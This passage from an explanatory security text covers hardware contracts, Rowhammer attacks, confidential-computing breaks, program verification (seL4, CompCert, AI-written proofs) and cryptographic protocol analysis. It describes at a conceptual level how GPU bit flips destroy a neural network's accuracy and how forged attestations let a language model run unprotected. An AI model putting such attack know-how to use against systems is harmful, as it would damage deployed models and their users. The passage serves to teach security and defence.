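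The underlying problem is that processor manuals rarely state what timing may reveal. Researchers have proposed hardware contracts to fill this gap. A contract specifies what an observer may learn from each run of a program, such as the branches it takes and the addresses it accesses. A processor obeys the contract if, for every program p and every two starting states s and s′,

contract(p, s) = contract(p, s′) ⇒ observed(p, s) = observed(p, s′).

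If the contract allows no observable difference between two runs, the real hardware must not produce one either. This is noninterference applied to the processor. A programmer can prove that a program keeps its secrets under the contract, and the proof holds for every processor that satisfies the contract.

Arm, Intel and RISC-V already publish limited contracts, in the form of lists of instructions whose running time doesn't depend on the data they process. Proofs that a processor obeys a fuller contract exist mainly for small open-source designs. A contract covers only the observations it defines, so it doesn't rule out leaks through the chip's power use unless it includes power among them.

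### Rowhammer

Meltdown and Spectre reveal data, but Rowhammer, the attack on memory chips, changes it. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, arranges the bits in rows, and refreshes every row's charge many times a second. Accessing a row slightly disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows. If a program accesses one row often enough before the next refresh, a bit in a nearby row can flip.

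The problem has worsened as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which flipping a bit took 139,000 accesses in older DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4, and 4,800 in one type of phone memory.

A single bit flip can defeat a page table. In the earlier example, the entry for the program's stack contained physical page 0x87FAB, which differs by one bit from 0x87FAF, the page that held the program's root table. If that bit flipped in the entry, the program could write to its own root table through its stack address and give itself access to any page in the machine. The processor would still check permissions as designed, but it would use entries that the kernel didn't write.

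Many memory chips try to prevent these bit flips by tracking the most heavily used rows and refreshing their neighbours early. The tracker has limited space, and attackers can overload it by accessing many rows at once. A newer design counts every row's accesses so that the chip can refresh the neighbours before the count reaches a set limit. If the chip always does so, and the manufacturer has set the limit low enough for the weakest cells, the design would structurally guarantee that no pattern of accesses can flip a bit. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used it.

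### Bit flips in neural networks

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on the separate memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most neural networks. Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs, with error correction turned off. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

They then used four of these flips to attack five image-recognition networks. The attacker and the victim took turns running programs on the same A6000. The networks stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for the exponent. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which can overwhelm everything else the network calculates.

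Two of the flips hit this bit. One of them reduced the accuracy of the ResNet50 network from 80.26% to 0.08%, slightly worse than choosing among the 1,000 categories at random. This was the worst result from 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to reduce accuracy by more than 99% on average. The other two flips hit less important bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. One flip can therefore make a network useless, but the attackers did not use one to produce a particular wrong answer. Any proof about a trained network depends on its weights staying the same, and this attack changes them.

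Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each block of data so that any two valid blocks differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, only one valid block is a single bit away, and the memory restores it. If two bits flip, the memory can detect an error but can't identify the original block. If three flip, the data may be one bit away from a different valid block, in which case the memory "corrects" it to the wrong value.

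On the A6000, error correction slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Lin and colleagues considered this overhead acceptable for stopping their attack, and NVIDIA recommended error correction. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) bypassed it with a stronger attack. With error correction off, the new attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. The researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the banks they tested.

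With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also gained full control of the computer with error correction on. Triple flips can pass unnoticed, and after detecting a double flip the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough to use the corrupted data. Two earlier attacks on GPU page tables ran with the IOMMU off, but GPUThor assumes it is on.

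All four of these GPUs use GDDR6 memory. The largest AI models usually run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which often has built-in error correction. GPUHammer caused no bit flips in the A100, which uses high-bandwidth memory, but that test covered only one A100 and used a much weaker attack.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Page tables protect programs from each other but not from the kernel. In a cloud data centre, customers run virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, under a hypervisor that the cloud company controls. Confidential computing aims to protect these machines even from the hypervisor. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and blocks unauthorised access to it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report of which software the machine started with, which the customer can check before sending any secrets. AMD's version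 is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

Several recent attacks on SEV-SNP needed only software. *StackWarp* (2026) describes an attack that moves a protected machine's stack pointer, the register that locates its current working data. The attacker controls the hypervisor and uses an undocumented control bit while running on the same core as the victim. The researchers recovered a private key from a single faulty signature, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). AMD had released updates for most of the affected processors by October 2025.

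*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacks the table that SEV-SNP uses to protect each page of memory. AMD's security processor fills in this table when the computer starts. Its writes travel through a network inside the chip, which the motherboard's firmware helps to configure, and AMD's security model treats that firmware as untrusted. The attack misdirects the writes, leaving the table incorrectly set up while SEV-SNP reports that everything is ready. The attacker can then read a customer's memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (2026) reports that the attack worked every time and that AMD has issued firmware updates. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) causes the same security processor to write values chosen by the attacker, which makes it a confused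 deputy like Hardy's compiler.

A proof of the design might not have prevented these attacks. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) builds a mathematical model of AMD's system from its specification. But StackWarp used a control bit that AMD had not documented, and Fabricked depended on the chip routing memory requests differently than documented. A model that follows the documentation would include neither the control bit nor the chip's actual routing.

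Other attacks use a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. One of them, TEE.fail, announced in October 2025, works on both Intel and AMD servers and costs less than $1,000 to build. These servers use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). An attacker can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them later. The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key and used it to sign false reports for machines with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for confidential GPUs while running a language model's interface unprotected.

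An attack on an AMD server extracted keys from OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, even though the library's code was constant-time. Constant-time code hides a secret from someone who watches addresses and timing, but this attacker could also watch the encrypted values.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) presented a $159 device that makes memory ignore selected writes. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, so it can't detect that the data is out of date. The researchers used this to forge an attestation on Intel TDX. The effect on AMD's system is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

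Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks outside the scope of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan to fix TEE.fail. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier objects that this technology is supposed to protect against physical access. AMD excluded such attacks in its technical documents, so it hasn't broken a formal promise, but customers who don't trust a cloud company have little reason to trust the people with physical access to its servers.

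Intel has said that an update can't change how its current server processors encrypt memory, so better encryption would need new hardware. Its earlier design for personal computers protected against replayed data and did not use deterministic encryption, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. Some services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in one. The guarantee then depends on physical security, as it did for Anderson's panel in 1972.

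## Proving that a program meets its specification

Page tables keep programs apart only if the kernel fills them in correctly. The type checkers, memory tags and capabilities described so far can't establish that on their own. They rule out certain mistakes in any program but don't check whether a particular program does its intended job. A program proof starts from a specification, which describes what the program should do, and shows that the code satisfies it on every input. Specialists used to spend years on one proof. AI models can now write many of these proofs, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

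### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

Suppose a bank adds up a day's n deposits, which it stores in a list d with positions 0 to n − 1:

```
total := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    total := total + d[i]
    i := i + 1
```

A precondition is what must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is what must be true afterwards. The precondition here is that n is not negative and the list has n items. The postcondition is that total = d[0] + … + d[n − 1]. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced a notation for such claims, now usually written {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

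The loop might run a million times, so the proof needs one argument that covers every pass. A loop invariant is a condition that holds each time the program reaches the top of the loop. This one works:

0 ≤ i ≤ n and total = d[0] + … + d[i − 1].

The proof has three parts:

1. At the start, i and total are both 0, and the sum of no deposits is 0.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and i < n. Position i then exists in the list. The pass adds d[i] to the total and increases i by one, so the total again covers every deposit before position i, and i is still at most n.
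3. The loop ends only when i ≥ n. The invariant requires i ≤ n, so i = n, and the invariant becomes the postcondition.

The loop does finish, because n − i falls by one on each pass and the loop stops when it reaches zero.

If the programmer writes "while i <= n" by mistake, the second part fails, because d[n] doesn't exist. The precondition must also limit the size of the deposits, so that the total can't overflow.

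A loop invariant is a weaker requirement than the invariants in earlier sections, which hold in every reachable state. It may be false between the two lines of the loop body, where the total already includes d[i] but i has not yet increased.

### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

People rarely write out these steps by hand. A tool called a verification condition generator takes the code and its specification and produces a list of statements to prove, such as the three above. An automatic solver like Z3 can then try to prove each one. This takes little human effort when it works, but solvers rely on heuristics and often run out of time.

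The heuristics also change. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, returns to some memory-copying code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was the same, but the latest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. He expected to spend several days on longer time limits and extra hints, and gave the job to an AI agent instead. (Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells the proof tools.)

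A solver is also a large program, and a bug in it could make it accept a false statement. Proof assistants reduce this risk by having a small component, the kernel, check that every inference follows the rules of logic. The software that searches for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated, because the kernel rejects any invalid step.

The proof assistant Isabelle does this with an abstract type, like the type Amount that kept out negative transfers. A theorem is a value of this type, and the only constructors are the rules of logic, so other code can't make a false theorem. Milner developed the idea in the 1970s. Lean records each proof as a data structure that separate checkers can examine. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that people have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely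 to be in another. In November 2026 the organisation that develops Lean used its checker on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to about 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read.

### Refinement

A postcondition describes the result of one piece of code. But a kernel or a bank's server runs indefinitely and responds to requests, so its specification is usually a second, simpler system with its own states and steps. A refinement proof shows that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation.

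The proof needs a relation R(s, t), which means that the program's state t represents the specification's state s. The program's starting state must represent a starting state of the specification. After that, each step of the program must match an allowed step:

R(s, t) and t → t′ ⇒ there is an s′ such that s → s′ and R(s′, t′).

In the example with two accounts, the specification's state is the pair of balances (a, b), and the specification permits a transfer of x from A when 0 ≤ x ≤ a. The total is always 100 pounds, so a programmer might store only A's balance in pence, p. Then R requires p = 100a and b = 100 − a. To make the transfer, the program checks that 0 ≤ 100x ≤ p and subtracts 100x from p. The new value of p is 100(a − x), which represents (a − x, b + x), the state that the specification reaches. If the programmer forgets the check, p can become −2,000, which represents (−20,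 120), a state that no step in the specification leads to.

By induction, every execution of the program matches an execution of the specification. No execution of the specification has an overdraft, so the program never has one either. An engineer can therefore prove such rules about the simple specification, and they will also hold for the complicated program.

Working in this order can also reveal mistakes early. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the blockchain developer Category Labs describes starting with a design document for a rule about account balances, before anyone had written the code. It found its first bug while trying to prove that accounts could always pay their fees. It later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to its model.

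When a specification leaves some choices open, such as which of several waiting programs to run next, refinement doesn't preserve secrecy. An implementation could base the choice on a secret and so reveal it, even though the specification allows each step.

### From seL4's specification to its machine code

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) applied refinement to a complete operating system kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. Their Isabelle proof connects three descriptions of the kernel.

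The abstract specification states the effect of each request to the kernel, but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote this version in Haskell, ran ordinary programs on it in a simulator, and used a tool to translate it into Isabelle. They then wrote the C code by hand, because Haskell needs a large support system with a garbage collector, which would have been harder to verify than the kernel itself. C also let them optimise for speed.

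One refinement proof connects the first two descriptions, and another connects the second to the C. A mistake in the translation from Haskell can't invalidate the result, because the theorem relates the C to the abstract specification, and the Haskell version only helped the team prove it.

About 80% of the properties the team proved were about preserving invariants. If a kernel keeps its waiting threads in a doubly linked list, for instance, every backward link has to point to the right item. Any pointer operation elsewhere in the kernel might damage the list, so checking only the functions that use it isn't enough. Adding an item also breaks the invariant for a moment, so other code must not run until the item is fully added. The team therefore designed the kernel to run with interrupts mostly switched off, and the proof covered only a single processor.

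The work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Testing and early use had exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began, and verification exposed another 144.

The original seL4 proof covered the C code but not the machine code compiled from it, so the compiler was part of the trusted computing base. For some processors, the project later added an automatic check that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code requires. This check uses solvers, including Z3, which the project acknowledges provide less assurance than Isabelle.

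### What the seL4 theorems guarantee

Functional correctness means that the C code does only what the specification allows. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists many common errors that this rules out. The kernel never overflows a buffer, follows a null pointer or uses a pointer to the wrong type of data. It never leaks memory or frees memory that is still in use, and its arithmetic never overflows or divides by zero. Safe Rust rules out only some of these errors.

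But a kernel could follow its specification and still be insecure. If the specification let any program overwrite any file, correct code would too. The project therefore proved security theorems about the specification, which also hold for the code because the code refines the specification.

Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation. Confidentiality, a form of noninterference, means that a program can't learn another program's information without authorisation. The project had to remove the open choices from its specification before it could prove confidentiality, for the reason given above. Another theorem covers availability, which means that one program can't interfere with another's access to resources.

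Each theorem holds only if an engineer sets up the system in certain ways. Integrity fails if two supposedly isolated programs start with capabilities to write to each other's memory. Confidentiality is guaranteed only between programs that the kernel schedules in separate domains. On some configurations, a verified start-up program distributes capabilities according to a description of which programs should have access to what.

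These theorems allow a system to include unverified code. An audio driver running on seL4 may still have a buffer overflow, and an attacker who exploits it could stop the sound. If the driver has no capability for the rest of the system, the attacker can't use the driver to damage anything else.

### The assumptions behind seL4, and its record

The proof depends on the following assumptions, which seL4 publishes:

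- The hand-written assembly code is correct. The current Arm version has about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a valid starting state.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel's low-level code manages the caches and the TLB correctly.
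- Devices with direct memory access are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information could leak. The project knows that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

A less obvious assumption concerns virtual memory. The kernel's own memory accesses go through page tables, so a bad table could disrupt the kernel itself. The team worked out which conditions would prevent this and proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle did not check that the list of conditions was complete. The proof also assumes that the logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly. The team considers these two assumptions much less likely to be wrong than the others.

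The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the kernel's verified code since it finished that proof in 2009. It has found defects in versions of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover, including the version that runs on several processors at once. Even in verified versions, it has found small defects in every category of unverified code, such as the boot code.

These are the project's own figures, and a defect count depends on how hard people look. But the same developers work on the verified and unverified code, and users run both. Careful developers or a lack of scrutiny would presumably have kept defects down in both, so the difference is good evidence that the proof reduced defects in the verified code.

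### CompCert and the preservation of behaviour

A proof about C code is of little use if the compiler changes what the code does. For example, an error in the compiler's optimiser might remove the guard on a bank transfer. seL4's binary check examines one compiled program for such changes. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed and verified in Rocq, has a theorem that covers every program it compiles.

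For a source program S and a compiled program T, the theorem is roughly

compile(S) = T and S has no undefined behaviour ⇒ every behaviour of T is a behaviour of S.

A program's behaviour here means its sequence of inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes or runs forever. The compiler may therefore rearrange calculations or remove variables as long as this behaviour stays the same. The proof is again a refinement. CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, and a separate proof for each translation matches the steps of the translated program to those of the version before it.

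CompCert's correctness theorem allows the compiler to reject a program. The theorem doesn't apply if the source program contains a buffer overflow, because the program's behaviour is then undefined. It also doesn't cover running time, so CompCert could in principle turn constant-time code into code whose running time leaks a secret.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that avoided undefined behaviour, so each had only one correct output. They compiled each program with different compilers and compared the outputs. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

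Researchers testing compilers with Csmith found errors in the optimisation stages of every compiler except CompCert, whose verified versions of those stages had none of these errors. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith couldn't find a case of wrong output. seL4 quotes them as saying they spent about six CPU-years looking for one.

They did find errors in parts of CompCert that its proof did not cover. Some were in an early front end, which translated the text of a C program into the first language the proof covered. In another case, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction with a number too large for the 16 bits available, because its formal model of the processor did not include that limit. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected the result.

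Csmith was good at finding errors of this type elsewhere, so its failure to find any here is stronger evidence than an ordinary clean test.

### How AI has changed the cost of proofs

Proof assistants suit AI models well because they reject invalid proofs, so a model can make many mistakes without doing harm. Baldur, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, wrote an entire Isabelle proof at once. If Isabelle rejected it, the model tried again using the failed proof and the error message. Together with an older tool, Baldur solved nearly 66% of its test problems, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024).

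Those were separate theorems, but a verification project also needs someone to plan thousands of them. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps alone but still needed him as a "project manager". Working with Claude Code, one researcher verified the Move borrow checker in 27 working days.

In February 2026 the company Theorem reported a much larger saving. Its AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were correct. This took about two person-days, and Theorem estimates it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. Theorem's *lf-lean* explains that a program derived the specification of each translation from the original Rocq code. Most software has no earlier version that can serve as its specification, so a 350-fold saving is unlikely for software in general.

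AI has brought similar savings in verifying cryptographic protocols. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500, a job that had earlier taken three specialists five months.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a project, announced by Anthropic and Theorem in October 2026, that avoided writing most specifications from scratch. The project used 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important software. Each library in OSS-Fuzz already has at least one fuzzing entry point, a short program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library.

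Anthropic's model Claude turned each of these tests into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size:

for every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the no-crash proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failures of assertions, the checks programmers put in their own code.

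Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq checked them. The proofs cover compiled RISC-V machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. They run to 180 million lines, according to the journalist Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but the property proved is much weaker. An image decoder that always produced the wrong picture would satisfy it as long as it never crashed.

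If a program can crash, any attempt to prove that it can't will fail, and where the proof fails can help locate the bug. The project found hundreds of bugs, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report. In one library, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the allowed memory. Another library could read outside the allowed memory, but only after a particular sequence of file operations. The project also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

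One bug in an image decoder needed an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because they can run more of them, so they could easily miss this bug for years. But the bug was close to the limit of what the theorem covers, and a similar bug that needed a slightly larger file would be outside the guarantee.

The proofs apply to programs that run on a single thread, include all their libraries in one file, and run on a model of RISC-V and Linux. Most computers use x86 or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code, so the proofs don't strictly cover the copy of a library on an ordinary laptop. An application may also call a library in ways that the library's fuzz tests never do. Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to reduce costs further.

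### The remaining human work

OSS-Fuzz supplied ready-made tests because "don't crash" is a sensible rule for almost any program. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that for any more specific rule, someone must first define how the application should behave.

A later Anthropic experiment suggests how much this matters. Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs, which no proof assistant checked. It found eight when given only the source code, and all 21 when the researchers also told it which invariant the code was supposed to preserve, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Some recent models could recall many of the older bugs from training, which may have raised the scores, but memory is unlikely to explain the gap because the same model took both tests.

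An AI model can write specifications too. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that this may give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, said his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its tests then found more faults in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but the seL4 project also runs hundreds of tests on every change to its code. Some cover functions already verified, to check that the specification describes what the developers intended.

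## Verified cryptographic protocols and their implementations

A proof about a kernel covers one machine, but most programs exchange messages over networks that their owners don't control. A cryptographic protocol is a set of rules for what each side sends and what it checks before continuing. Researchers can prove that a protocol protects its secrets whatever an attacker on the network does. Most of these proofs cover only the protocol's design, so the software that implements it can still contain mistakes. In 2026, Microsoft and Google DeepMind published large proofs about cryptographic code already in wide use.

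### What a protocol proof claims

In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described the attacker that most protocol proofs still assume. This attacker controls the network, so they can read, block, alter and replay any message, or send new ones under somebody else's name. They may also be a legitimate user with their own keys. But they can't break the cryptography, so they learn nothing from an encrypted message unless they have the key.

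A proof usually establishes secrecy and authentication. Secrecy means that the attacker never learns certain listed values, such as the key for a conversation. Authentication means that if Bob finishes the protocol believing he is talking to Alice, then Alice did take part in a conversation with Bob, and they agree on the values they exchanged.

Let K be the set of everything the attacker can work out so far. K grows with every message on the network, and the attacker can extend it using rules like these:

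- From a message with several parts, obtain each part.
- From any value and anybody's public key, obtain the value encrypted with that key.
- From an encrypted value and the matching private key, obtain the value.

Secrecy of a value s is then the invariant s ∉ K. The proof has to cover any number of conversations running at once, because the attacker can use messages from one in another.

### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

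Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that lets two people confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key but only Bob has the private key to decrypt it. Here {m}Bob means the message m encrypted with Bob's public key. Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob each generate for a single conversation. Without the steps for looking up public keys, the protocol has three messages:

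1. Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice}Bob
2. Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb}Alice
3. Alice → Bob: {Nb}Bob

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that Bob has replied. Bob concludes the same about Alice when he receives Nb. They can then use the two numbers as shared secrets.

Gavin Lowe found an attack in 1995, 17 years later. It begins when Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Mallory, a legitimate user who turns out to be dishonest:

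1. Alice → Mallory: {Na, Alice}Mallory
2. Mallory → Bob, posing as Alice: {Na, Alice}Bob
3. Bob → Alice, through Mallory: {Na, Nb}Alice
4. Alice → Mallory: {Nb}Mallory
5. Mallory → Bob, posing as Alice: {Nb}Bob

Mallory can't decrypt Bob's reply, so he passes it on to Alice. She finds in it the number she sent to Mallory, assumes Nb is Mallory's number, and encrypts it for him. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, and Mallory knows both secret numbers. In Lowe's example, Bob is a bank, and Mallory uses them to order a transfer from Alice's account to his own.

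Mallory gets Alice to decrypt a message for him, so he doesn't need to break any encryption. This makes Alice a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. In 1989 Needham himself, with Michael Burrows and Martín Abadi, had analysed the protocol using a logic that assumed the participants were honest, and they missed the attack.

Lowe's fix adds one field to the second message, Bob's name:

Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb, Bob}Alice

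In the attack, Alice now expects Mallory's name, finds Bob's, and stops.

The fix also makes it possible to prove that Nb stays secret. Bob sends Nb only in the second message, which only Alice can decrypt. She forwards Nb only if the name in that message matches the person she is contacting. The name is Bob's, so she encrypts Nb for Bob. Every message containing Nb can therefore be decrypted only by Alice or only by Bob, so Nb never enters K. In the original protocol, the proof fails at the step where Alice chooses whom to encrypt Nb for.

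The proof assumes that Alice's and Bob's private keys are secret. It also assumes that their software can distinguish names from random numbers, since otherwise Mallory might pass off one kind of message as another.

### Searching for attacks automatically

In 1996 Lowe showed that a model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model, could find his attack. The checker found no attack on a small model of the corrected protocol. He then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply one on the small model.

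Models like these are called symbolic because they treat messages as expressions and encryption as perfect. ProVerif and Tamarin can analyse them with an unlimited number of conversations. No algorithm can settle every such case, so both tools may run forever on some protocols. ProVerif simplifies the protocol in ways that can add behaviours but never remove any. If it finds no attack on the simplified version, the original has none either, but some of the attacks it reports may be impossible in the original. Tamarin starts from a violation, such as the attacker knowing Nb, and works backwards through the steps that could have led to it. If every route ends in a contradiction, the violation can't happen. When the search doesn't finish, a person can guide it by proving intermediate results.

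Getting a verification tool to finish its analysis can be difficult. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) announced that Verifpal, a tool designed to be easier to use, could for the first time finish analysing a model of the Signal messaging protocol with an active attacker. The analysis takes minutes but covers only three messages. Verifpal's developer had analysed a similar model with ProVerif ten years earlier.

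### Limits on an attacker's chance of success

Real encryption isn't as perfect as symbolic models assume. Suppose a bank encrypts payment orders by combining each bit with a secret random bit using XOR, which gives 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. A computer stores the character "3" as 00110011 and "9" as 00111001. An attacker who doesn't know the key can still change a £30 payment to £90 by flipping the fifth and seventh bits of the encrypted "3". Practical protocols add a code that detects such changes, but if a protocol omits it, a symbolic analysis will miss the attack unless its model includes a rule for flipping bits.

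The computational model treats messages as strings of bits, and the attacker as any program with a limited running time. The proof is by reduction. It shows how to turn any program that breaks the protocol into one that solves a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. A simplified bound might be

Pr[attack succeeds] ≤ n·ε + q²/2¹²⁹.

Here n is the number of conversations, and ε is the greatest chance that any feasible program solves the hard problem. The factor n appears because the reduction often has to guess which conversation the attacker will break. The second term accounts for the chance that two of q random 128-bit nonces are equal. If n and q are both 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, and ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the first term is 2⁻⁶⁰ and the second is 2⁻⁴⁹. The attacker's chance is then about one in 560 trillion.

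This guarantee is probabilistic, but it is far stronger than the one from Arm's memory tags, which an attacker can guess one time in sixteen. Its main weakness is that ε is small only if the underlying mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. A large enough quantum computer would solve the problems behind most of today's public-key cryptography. Computational proofs also take more work than symbolic ones, although tools such as CryptoVerif can help. Researchers often analyse important protocols both ways.

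### How analysis changed TLS 1.3

TLS protects connections between browsers and websites. Researchers found many of the flaws in earlier versions after companies had deployed those versions. The standards body invited researchers to analyse the drafts of version 1.3 before releasing it in 2018.

Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled an October 2015 draft of TLS 1.3 in Tamarin, together with a proposed feature that let a server ask for a user's signature partway through a connection. They found an attack similar to Lowe's. Alice connects to Mallory's server while Mallory connects to her bank, and both connections are then interrupted and resumed. Mallory can make everything Alice signs identical on the two connections. When the bank asks for a signature, he forwards the request to Alice and sends her answer to the bank, which accepts him as Alice. The final standard prevents this by tying a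 resumed connection to the original one, including the server's identity.

Another change protected the choice of algorithms, which the two sides agree on at the start of a TLS connection. In TLS 1.2 the server's signature didn't cover this negotiation, so in the 2015 Logjam attack someone on the network could switch a connection to a weak key exchange that many servers still supported. In TLS 1.3 the server signs everything the two sides have exchanged up to that point, including this negotiation.

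The models behind the published proofs still did not allow for a device that uses the same pre-shared key both to start and to accept connections. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described the Selfie attack, which exploits this gap. An attacker sends the device's messages back to it, and the device connects to itself but treats the connection as one with the partner that shares its key.

### How analysis changed Signal's PQXDH

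Someone could record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later with a quantum computer. In 2023 Signal introduced PQXDH, a new way to start a conversation, to prevent this. Bob leaves several public keys on Signal's server so that Alice can write to him while he is offline. In the older part of the method, called Diffie–Hellman, each side combines its own private keys with the other's public keys, and both arrive at the same secrets, D₁, D₂ and D₃. (There may be a fourth.) Alice also uses one of Bob's post-quantum keys to create another secret, S, and an encrypted copy of it that only Bob can decrypt. The key for the conversation is

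key = F(D₁, D₂, D₃, S),

where F mixes its inputs so that an attacker needs all of them. A quantum computer could recover the first three secrets, but should not be able to recover S.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues, one of them from Signal, analysed PQXDH with ProVerif and CryptoVerif and found two problems in its specification. One was that Bob signs both his older keys and his post-quantum keys, but the specification did not require software to encode them differently. An attacker might therefore pass off one kind of key as the other, which violates the same sort of assumption as confusing a name with a random number. Signal's own app wasn't vulnerable because its two kinds of key have very different lengths.

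The other problem was that the usual definition of security for post-quantum encryption doesn't tie a secret, such as S, to one public key. An attacker who had stolen one of Bob's post-quantum keys could decrypt S, re-encrypt it for another of Bob's keys, and forward it without either side noticing. Kyber, which Signal chose, happens to prevent this by mixing the public key into the secret, but the specification also allowed other algorithms. Signal revised the specification, and the researchers proved security properties of the new version.

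PQXDH only partly protects against quantum computers. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the protocol's mutual authentication still depends on an older mathematical assumption. An attacker who already had a quantum computer when a conversation began might be able to impersonate one side.

### KRACK and a proof that left out key installation

The Wi-Fi security standard WPA2 uses a handshake in which a device and a router agree on a key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and authenticates both sides. In 2017, when WPA2 protected most Wi-Fi networks, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that affected nearly every Wi-Fi device but did not contradict the 2005 theorem.

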